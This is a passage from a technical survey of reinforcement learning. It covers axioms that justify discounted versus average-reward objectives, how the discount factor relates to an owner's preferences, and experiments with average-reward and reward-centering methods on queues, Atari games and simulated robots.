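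That axiom also excludes average reward. In the two-loop problem, an agent that always goes right averages 0.4, but one that goes right for the first n trips and left forever after averages 0.2, however large n is, so its average never approaches 0.4 as n grows. Pitis describes the axiom as a mild form of impatience, so the seven axioms can't be a neutral test between discounting and averaging.

Pitis also showed that, for any fixed γ below 1, a designer who knows the owner's utilities can choose rewards that make the owner's favourite policy optimal under discounting too. But the resulting values may rank the other policies wrongly, which matters if the agent can't represent the favourite.

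Suppose the agent starts on the high path and cannot represent jumping off the middle path. It can stay on the high path forever, which the owner values at 50, or jump once and then stay on the middle path forever. If a jump from the high path has a reward of −2, as in Pitis's numbers, the owner values the second plan at −2. In the fixed-γ version, jumping scores 10 higher than staying for every γ, so the agent jumps. The discounted ranking is therefore wrong even with only one starting state, where the disagreement between states that worried Naik and colleagues cannot arise.

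### Which condition removes the discount

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives a similar formula from fewer assumptions. It adds one axiom, memorylessness, to the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions on preferences over finite sequences of states and actions. Memorylessness means that preferences between possible futures do not depend on what has already happened. As in Pitis's formula, each transition has a reward and a positive multiplier.

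To remove the multiplier, they needed a stronger axiom, additivity, which also keeps trade-offs between a future and other outcomes of a lottery the same after any past. Let t be a transition with reward r and multiplier m, and let F be a future with utility u. Additivity makes two coin tosses equally good. One gives t followed by F on heads and nothing on tails, while the other gives t alone on heads and F alone on tails. Doubling the expected utilities gives

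$$r + m u = r + u,$$

so m must be 1 unless u is zero. The owner then adds up rewards without any discount.

Neither axiom implies a single γ between 0 and 1. Memorylessness allows the multiplier to differ between transitions, and additivity requires it to be 1. A fixed γ such as 0.99 therefore needs further justification. One possible reason is a constant risk of stopping, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention as a way to reproduce a discount within their undiscounted model. Their axioms also cover only finite sequences. To compare policies that run forever, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh take the limit of the utilities as the sequences grow, but that limit may not exist.

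### Reading γ off an owner's choices

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked exactly which preferences make this true, and looked for axioms that would cover discounted and average reward together.

They also began with the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, applied to finite histories of observations and actions. Their additional axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns the effect of putting a transition t in front of a history. For any histories A and B, the owner must be indifferent between two lotteries:

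$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\,(t \text{ then } A) + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma}\,(t \text{ then } B) + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,A.$$

The fractions are probabilities. In words, the difference between A and B matters γ times as much after t as it does now.

Suppose t is a step of waiting with no reward, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. At γ = 0.5 the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The table shows what these lotteries are worth to owners with different discount factors.

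| Owner's discount factor | 2/3 chance of A after waiting, 1/3 chance of B now | 2/3 chance of B after waiting, 1/3 chance of A now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| 0.9 | 7.33 | 5.73 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 6.00 |

Only the owner with a discount factor of 0.5 is indifferent. Owners with other discount factors are each indifferent at different odds, so an interviewer could find anyone's γ by varying the odds. An owner who does not discount is indifferent at even odds, because one of the histories is delayed in either case and this owner doesn't mind which.

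Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five axioms exactly when some reward function and discount represent them, with the utility of t followed by a history h equal to

$$u(t \text{ then } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The discount γ may vary with the transition, as in Pitis's formula, but only between 0 and 1. An algorithm can construct the rewards and discounts from the owner's comparisons. If the owner prefers some histories to others, those preferences determine γ, so an engineer who changes γ changes the goal.

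### From histories to endless policies

A continuing task never produces a complete history, so Bowling and colleagues need a rule for comparing policies. They consider one policy at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the histories it has produced by each step are at least as good as the other's. Under this rule, the better policy is the one with the higher discounted value if γ is a constant below 1, and the one with the higher average reward if γ = 1, because its total reward then eventually overtakes the other's and stays ahead.

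Both discounted and average reward can therefore express a genuine goal, though average reward does not match this rule exactly. If two policies have the same average reward but one also receives a million at the start, its total is higher at every later step, so the rule prefers it, while average reward treats the two as equal. At γ = 1 the rule is effectively a form of overtaking, so it cannot rank the alternating streams when c is between 0 and 2.

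*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the rule for endless policies as a separate choice about how preferences over policies relate to preferences over outcomes, and leaves other choices open. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as axiomatically settled, but this is true only for someone who accepts both the five axioms and that rule. The alternating streams are a reason to want a different rule.

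### Can γ be part of the problem?

Sutton and Barto concluded that γ has no role in defining the control problem under function approximation. This conflicts with the 2023 theorem if it is meant to cover every possible owner. If an owner consistently chooses between delayed lotteries as someone with γ = 0.5 would, then γ is part of that owner's goal, just as the rewards are.

Function approximation limits what the agent can do, but it doesn't remove γ from that goal. Bowling and colleagues extend their result to a designer who sees more than the agent does. In the alternating two-state example, the designer can know which state the agent is in and value its rewards accordingly, even though the agent must act the same way in both.

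The theorem also supplies a ranking of the representable policies that discounting is said to leave unranked, but critics have already rejected this ranking. Each history begins with the agent's first observation, so the owner compares policies by what they produce from the start. With a constant γ below 1, this comparison uses the start-state objective. Naik and colleagues would object, as before, that the first few steps count too much. The axioms show that such a goal is coherent, but they don't show that any particular owner has it.

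The theorem doesn't support setting γ to 0.99 to make training more stable, since this γ doesn't come from anyone's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly distinguishes economists, who treat the discount factor as a basic part of a person's preferences, from reinforcement learning researchers, who often choose it as a tuning parameter. The survey suggests that Pitis gives an axiomatic interpretation of the discount factor's computational role, but Pitis's axioms concern what an owner prefers and would be the same even if learning required no computation.

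### Separating time from risk

An owner may care about risk as well as delay, but these axioms rule out most such preferences. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between rewards of 0 and 1. An owner who dislikes variance enough wants the agent to choose whichever reward it hasn't received, so that the total is always 1. The best choice then depends on the first reward, which violates temporal γ-indifference. Adding that reward to the state removes the violation.

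Two other recent papers change the axioms. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a reward and a variable discount much as Pitis did, but applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment. This lets an owner value randomness in the agent's choices. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps a form of dynamic consistency but lets preferences depend on a running summary of the past.

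Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, treat attitudes to time and to risk as separate settings. In their example, an agent on a grid chooses one of six targets at different distances. They compared three attitudes to risk under exponential discounting, with γ = 0.8, and under hyperbolic discounting, with the weights 1/(1 + k) that lead people to abandon their plans. Each of the six combinations had a different best target.

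| Moves to reach target | Payoff (even chances) | Owner who prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 or 0 | Risk-neutral, hyperbolic |
| 4 | 70 or 0 | Risk-neutral, exponential |
| 6 | 40 or 10 | Mildly risk-averse, exponential |
| 8 | 20 for certain | Strongly risk-averse, exponential |
| 10 | 70 or 20 | Mildly risk-averse, hyperbolic |
| 12 | 40 or 30 | Strongly risk-averse, hyperbolic |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral owner choose a nearer target but makes both risk-averse owners choose more distant ones. With γ = 0.8, each further step of delay cuts a reward's weight by 20 percent. Under hyperbolic discounting, each of the first three steps cuts the weight by more than 20 percent, and each step after the fourth cuts it by less. A single γ cannot express all six preferences. An engineer who lowered γ to make an agent more cautious might get one that takes the nearest gamble.

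To pursue such goals, an agent has to track the time and the rewards it has already collected. Moghimi and colleagues used 50 Atari games to test whether tracking time matters. In 39 of them, an agent that kept to the preferences it had at the start beat one that applied those preferences afresh at every step. The median improvement was 18 percent, with three runs per game. Both agents used hyperbolic discounting, so the result is evidence for carrying out a plan consistently but not for hyperbolic discounting as a goal.

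Those games end, and the method must be changed to handle a continuing task. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight of each step relative to the one before rises towards 1, and the usual equations for endless problems no longer work. Moghimi and colleagues therefore cap this ratio at a value below 1. Discounting then becomes exponential from some step onwards, so an agent that runs forever would spend all but a finite part of its life under an ordinary fixed γ. Moghimi and colleagues also prove that, for owners with smooth attitudes to risk, the best choices become nearly risk-neutral over time, because discounting shrinks the later stakes.

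## Average-reward methods put to the test, 2021 to 2026

An owner who chooses average reward still needs an agent that can learn to maximize it. R-learning, which Schwartz proposed in 1993, had no proof of convergence and needed careful tuning. Since 2021, researchers have developed an average-reward method with a proof of convergence and tested others on simulated robots. They have also found that one idea behind these methods improves discounted agents.

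### Differential Q-learning

In Differential Q-learning, which Wan and colleagues published in 2021, the agent keeps a table of action values Q and an estimate r̂ of the best average reward. After taking action A in state S, receiving reward R and arriving in state S′, it computes a temporal-difference error, which is how much better or worse the step turned out than the table predicted:

$$\delta = R - \hat r + \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A).$$

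It then uses this error to adjust both the action value and the average:

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\delta, \qquad \hat r \leftarrow \hat r + \eta\alpha\delta.$$

The constant η sets how fast the average moves compared with the table.

The two-loop problem shows why the error can be used to estimate the average reward. Suppose the agent always goes right and its action values are accurate, but r̂ is 0.3 instead of the true 0.4. Every step then gives an error of 0.1, so r̂ rises. If r̂ is 0.5, every error is −0.1 and r̂ falls.

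The agent can also learn the average from exploratory steps. With accurate values, going left from state 0 is worth −1.8. The step gives a reward of 1, minus the average of 0.4, plus the next state's value of −2.4, which also comes to −1.8. The error is zero, so r̂ doesn't change. R-learning has to skip such steps because it compares the outcome with the value of the best action rather than the action taken.

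The proof of convergence starts from the fact that every change to r̂ is η times a change to the table, so r̂ always equals η times the sum of all the action values, plus a constant. If the values drift upwards, r̂ rises with them and pulls them back down, which keeps them finite without a discount factor. The method is therefore closely related to RVI Q-learning, an average-reward method from around 2000 that subtracts a function of the table, such as the value of one chosen state and action. Wan and colleagues extended the convergence proof for RVI Q-learning to cover their own method.

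They proved that r̂ converges to the best average reward, and that acting greedily on the table eventually earns it. Their theorem assumes that some policy leads from any state to any other, that the correct action values are unique up to an added constant, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, without trying any state-action pair infinitely more often than another.

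Wan and colleagues tested the method on a queue for ten servers. The agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front, and the reward for serving a customer equals their priority, which is 1, 2, 4 or 8. Over 80,000 steps, the average reward typically rose from 2.2, which an agent gets by accepting everyone, to about 2.6. The best possible average is close to 2.7, but the agent took a random action 10 percent of the time.

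RVI Q-learning could do as well as Differential Q-learning, but only with a good reference state-action pair. Wan and colleagues tried all 88 pairs. Those that occur often under the best policy worked well, and rare ones, such as those with all ten servers free, worked badly. An engineer would therefore have to know much of the solution in advance to choose well. Differential Q-learning needs no reference pair, and it performed well over a wide range of α and η.

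These results show that average-reward learning can be dependable when the agent stores its value estimates in a table. They do not show whether it beats discounting, because the only comparison was with another average-reward method. They also do not cover function approximation, which Wan and colleagues call a large part of the reason for studying average reward.

### Subtracting the average before discounting

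Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, put the discount factor back into the same update:

$$\delta = R - \hat r + \gamma \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A).$$

At γ = 1 this is Differential Q-learning. At lower values it is Q-learning with an estimate of the average subtracted from each reward.

The average reward r̄ is subtracted because, by Blackwell's expansion, every discounted value contains the constant r̄/(1 − γ), which is 100 times r̄ at γ = 0.99. The paper's example is a loop of three states, A, B and C, where the step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two steps give nothing, so the average reward is 1.

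| Discount factor | Values of A, B and C | The same values minus r̄/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

At γ = 0.99 the values differ by at most about 2, so a 1 percent error in one of them is half the full range of values. Centering also reduces ramping, Schwartz's name for the slow climb of estimates that start from zero.

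Centering leaves the goal unchanged. Naik, Wan and colleagues proved that when action values are stored in a table, they converge to the optimal discounted values minus a constant. In the two-loop problem at γ = 0.8, a centred agent would still learn to go left. Someone with a real time preference can therefore use the method too, although its inventors treat γ as a setting of the algorithm and average reward as the goal.

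"Reward Centering" compared Q-learning with and without centering on four tasks that never reset. One was the server queue, for which the agent kept its value estimates in a table. In the others, the agent moved a puck to changing targets, held a pendulum upright, or caught falling fruit in a crate. These three needed function approximation, either linear or with the neural network method DQN. The discount factors were 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1. The score was the average reward the agent collected while learning, over 15 to 50 runs per setting.

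On the queue task, ordinary Q-learning got worse as γ approached 1. The centred version did at least as well at every discount factor and kept improving up to γ = 1. The sizes of the learned values fit the explanation. At γ = 0.99, the uncentred values were about 268, roughly 100 times the average reward, while the centred values were 0.42. At γ = 0.999, the uncentred values reached only 1,434, short of 1,000 times the average reward (over 2,000), so they were probably still rising when training ended.

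The puck and pendulum tasks followed the same pattern. On the pendulum, uncentred DQN performed worse at discount factors above 0.9. But on the fruit-catching task with linear function approximation, ordinary Q-learning did well even at high discount factors.

That success depended on where zero fell on the reward scale. Adding a constant c to every reward in a continuing task adds c/(1 − γ) to every discounted value and c to every average, so it cannot change which policy is better. It can in an episodic task (if an agent receives −1 on each step until it reaches a goal, adding 1 to every reward makes all its policies equally good). Naik, Wan and colleagues added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in the queue task, and subtracted the same amount before scoring. Ordinary Q-learning learned at very different speeds in the five versions, while the centred agent learned at about the same speed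 in all of them. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the fruit task spoiled ordinary Q-learning's good results.

In 2019, Naik and his colleagues complained that most discounted methods become unstable near γ = 1. On these tasks, subtracting an estimate of the average reward from each reward largely fixes that problem within a discounted method. An engineer who wants a high average reward can then raise γ with much less risk, or set it to 1 and not have to consider the Blackwell threshold. Naik, Wan and colleagues also suggest starting an agent with a low γ, while it knows little, and raising it later. Without centering, each increase would force the agent to relearn a much larger constant in its value estimates.

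### Robots that fall over

Most tests with neural networks use MuJoCo's simulated robots, which usually come as episodic tasks that end when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. An average-reward agent cannot use this setup unchanged, because a robot that receives no reward forever after a fall has an average reward of zero. Researchers therefore stand the fallen robot back up, subtract a penalty called a reset cost from its reward, and continue the run.

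Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, adapted Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a discounted method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The theory behind TRPO guarantees a minimum improvement in discounted value, equal to an estimated gain minus a penalty for changing the policy. Multiplied by 1 − γ, that guarantee falls to minus infinity as γ approaches 1, so it says nothing about average reward. Zhang and Ross proved a replacement:

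$$\bar r(\pi') - \bar r(\pi) \ge \text{estimated gain} - 2(\kappa - 1)\,M\,D.$$

Here D measures how much the action probabilities change on average, and M is the largest expected size of an action's advantage over the old policy. Kemeny's constant, κ, is the mean number of steps needed to reach a state drawn from the stationary distribution, under the slowest-mixing policy. If the agent can reach every state quickly, κ is small and larger updates are safe. The practical algorithm, ATRPO, only approximates this rule, so it isn't guaranteed to improve the policy at every update.

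They trained both methods for 10 million steps on three robots, with 10 random seeds. Both methods received a penalty of 100 for each fall during training. The score was the total undiscounted reward until a fall or 1,000 steps, whichever came first, and a second test raised the limit to 10,000 steps. Of the discount factors they tried for TRPO, 0.99 worked best on HalfCheetah and Ant, and 0.95 worked best on Humanoid.

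TRPO with its best γ matched ATRPO on HalfCheetah, the easiest of the three tasks. On Humanoid, ATRPO scored 50.1 percent higher in the 1,000-step test and 913 percent higher in the 10,000-step test. The second figure is so large because scoring stops at the first fall. All ten ATRPO agents stayed upright for the full 10,000 steps, but half of the TRPO agents fell within about 450 steps. The robot in TRPO's best run was faster at first but fell after nearly 5,000 steps.

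A γ of 0.95 helps explain the falls. A penalty of 100 counts as only about 0.6 when it is 100 steps away, so the agent has little reason to avoid a stride that will unbalance it later. Raising γ would give the penalty more weight, but TRPO learned less well at higher values.

*RVI-SAC* (Hisaki and Ono, 2024) made a similar change to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a discounted method that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. The new version builds on RVI Q-learning. Its reference value is the mean of the best action values over a random batch of past states, smoothed over time. The engineer chooses how often the robot may fall, and the algorithm adjusts the reset penalty until the robot meets that limit.

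RVI-SAC was compared with SAC at several discount factors (γ) on six robots, with 10 seeds each. Runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and were scored by undiscounted total reward. RVI-SAC matched or beat SAC at SAC's best γ on five robots, and SAC won on HalfCheetah. The best γ for SAC was 0.99 on every robot except Swimmer, a snake-like robot that needed 0.999. Setting γ to 0.999 let SAC match RVI-SAC on Swimmer but lowered SAC's scores on the other five.

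The two methods received different rewards in this test, since ordinary SAC received no reward after a fall. Hisaki and Ono therefore also tested SAC with the automatic reset cost, at γ = 0.99, and RVI-SAC still did better on Ant.

Engineers using RVI-SAC don't have to tune γ, but they must choose a limit on falls. The reset cost also needs care if they set it by hand. On Ant, RVI-SAC did better with a fixed cost of 10 than with 0, 100, 250 or 500. Zhang and Ross had found that ATRPO's results hardly depended on the reset cost.

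In both comparisons, the discounted method learned from uncentred rewards. Average-reward methods subtract an average by design, so part of their advantage may come from that subtraction rather than from the absence of discounting. A fairer comparison would use a centred version of TRPO or SAC with a tuned discount factor.

In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), Adamczyk and three co-authors present another average-reward version of SAC. They report better results than three earlier average-reward methods, including ATRPO, so their main comparison does not bear on discounting. They also test ordinary SAC on Swimmer, with 30 seeds per setting. It struggles at the default γ of 0.99 and solves the task once γ is carefully tuned, but its performance is then sensitive to small changes in γ. Adamczyk and colleagues point out that average reward gives each policy a single score, so two policies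 can be compared by running them, whereas checking that a new policy has a higher discounted value from every state is infeasible in a large problem.

### Discounted agents in continuing tasks

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) is the largest study of continuing tasks from these years. It tested five well-known discounted algorithms, but no average-reward agents, on 15 robot tasks and six Atari games and scored them by average reward. Five of the robot tasks had no resets, five reset the robot when it fell or flipped over, and five let the agent decide when to reset. Each setting had ten runs.

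Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 usually hurt performance. On Humanoid with automatic resets, the average reward fell by between 42 and 75 percent, depending on the algorithm. The baseline for all such changes is the average reward of an agent that acts at random, so a fall of 100 percent means no better than random. On Swimmer without resets, the higher γ raised the average about eightfold for SAC and TD3, but lowered it by 89 percent for DDPG, an older relative of TD3. Adding 100 to every reward severely hurt performance in almost every case. On Humanoid with automatic resets, it made three of the four algorithms perform worse than random.

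They then added reward centering, which removed the harm from shifted rewards. Centering raised the reward collected during training by an average of 9 percent for PPO, 22 percent for TD3, 51 percent for DDPG and 158 percent for SAC over the 15 robot tasks. SAC's figure comes almost entirely from Swimmer, where the gain was over 2,000 percent. Its mean gain on the other 14 tasks was 7 percent. DQN gained 11 percent on average over the six Atari games.

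These gains may be slightly overstated. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu report the best result over all the settings they tried. They tried fifteen settings with centering (three discount factors, each with five step sizes for the average) and only two without it (two discount factors). The best of fifteen noisy results tends to be higher than the best of two, even if centering makes no difference.

On the small tasks of 2024, centering had kept γ from hurting performance. Here, performance still declined as γ approached 1 even with centering, though much less steeply than before, and Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu advise engineers to keep tuning γ.

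Some failures in continuing tasks have little to do with γ. When Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu added a small chance of a random reset on each step to the tasks without resets, SAC's average reward rose by about 200 percent on HumanoidStandup and almost 1,400 percent on Swimmer. On HumanoidStandup, one agent had got stuck in a poor position, and a reset freed it. On Swimmer, the angle of the robot's front tip drifted to −50 radians over a million steps, so the network kept receiving inputs it had not been trained on. Converting the angle to its equivalent between −π and π raised SAC's average reward about elevenfold without any resets. An average-reward agent would face the same drift, and Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu leave open whether such agents handle it any better.

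### A higher average and a better robot

These experiments can show which method earns more reward by the chosen score, but not whether that score is what an owner should want. For example, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu trained SAC in two ways. One agent counted the rewards that follow a reset, as in a continuing task, while the other counted only the rewards up to the reset, as in an episodic task. They then ran both agents for 10,000 steps in the continuing task, with a penalty of 10 for each reset.

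| Robot | Reward per step, trained on continuing task | Reward per step, trained on episodic task | Resets, continuing | Resets, episodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13.07 | 8.57 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Ant | 7.22 | 4.75 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Hopper | 4.20 | 3.96 | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d | 5.79 | 5.01 | 91.1 | 23.9 |

The Humanoid with the higher average reward fell about once every 60 steps. It learned to run recklessly because the penalty of 10 for each of its 164 falls lowered its average reward by only 0.16 per step. It is clearly the better robot by average reward, but few people would want a robot that falls so often.

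A defender of average reward can fairly reply that the penalty was too low. When Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu raised it from 1 to 100, SAC's resets on Humanoid fell from 215 to 2, and its reward per step, excluding penalties, barely changed. The reward should reflect how much the owner dislikes falls, whichever criterion the agent uses.

The same caution applies to an owner whose discount factor reflects a real preference for earlier reward. Zhang and Ross scored a policy by its undiscounted total reward over up to 10,000 steps, so TRPO's fast start on Humanoid counted for little. An owner who needed most of the distance covered in the first few seconds might have preferred TRPO's policy, and no result on Humanoid can show that preference to be wrong.

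### New uses in 2026

Researchers have recently applied average reward to new kinds of problems, mostly without comparing it with discounting. Shtossel and colleagues extended R-learning to actions that take varying amounts of time, and tested it on a two-state problem and on trading Bitcoin with real price data. They report improvements over two earlier average-reward methods.

Their method estimates reward per unit of time with a modified harmonic mean. A harmonic mean gives the right overall speed for two equal distances covered at different speeds, but it doesn't always equal total reward divided by total time, which is the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise. An agent that earns 1 in one second and 3 in the next has earned 4 in two seconds, a rate of 2, but the harmonic mean of 1 and 3 is 1.5. Shtossel and colleagues prove that the two rates agree when a step's reward is uncorrelated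 with the time it takes per unit of reward.

*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) studies an agent that receives no outside reward and explores by spreading its time as evenly as possible over all states and actions in the long run. The reward for taking an action in a state is −log d, where d is the share of time the agent spends on that state and action, so the reward is higher for whatever the agent rarely does. The average of this reward is the entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how even they are. The paper's algorithm computes the best policy directly from the transition probabilities. In small grid worlds, it explored about as well as methods that repeatedly run the policy to measure the shares.

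Adamczyk and colleagues argue that discounting does not suit their exploration goal, because it would even out discounted shares of time instead of actual ones. At γ = 0.99, a room that takes 1,000 steps to reach can have a discounted share of at most about 0.00004, even if the agent then stays there forever. Average reward fits here because of how they define exploration, so they could choose it before running any experiments.
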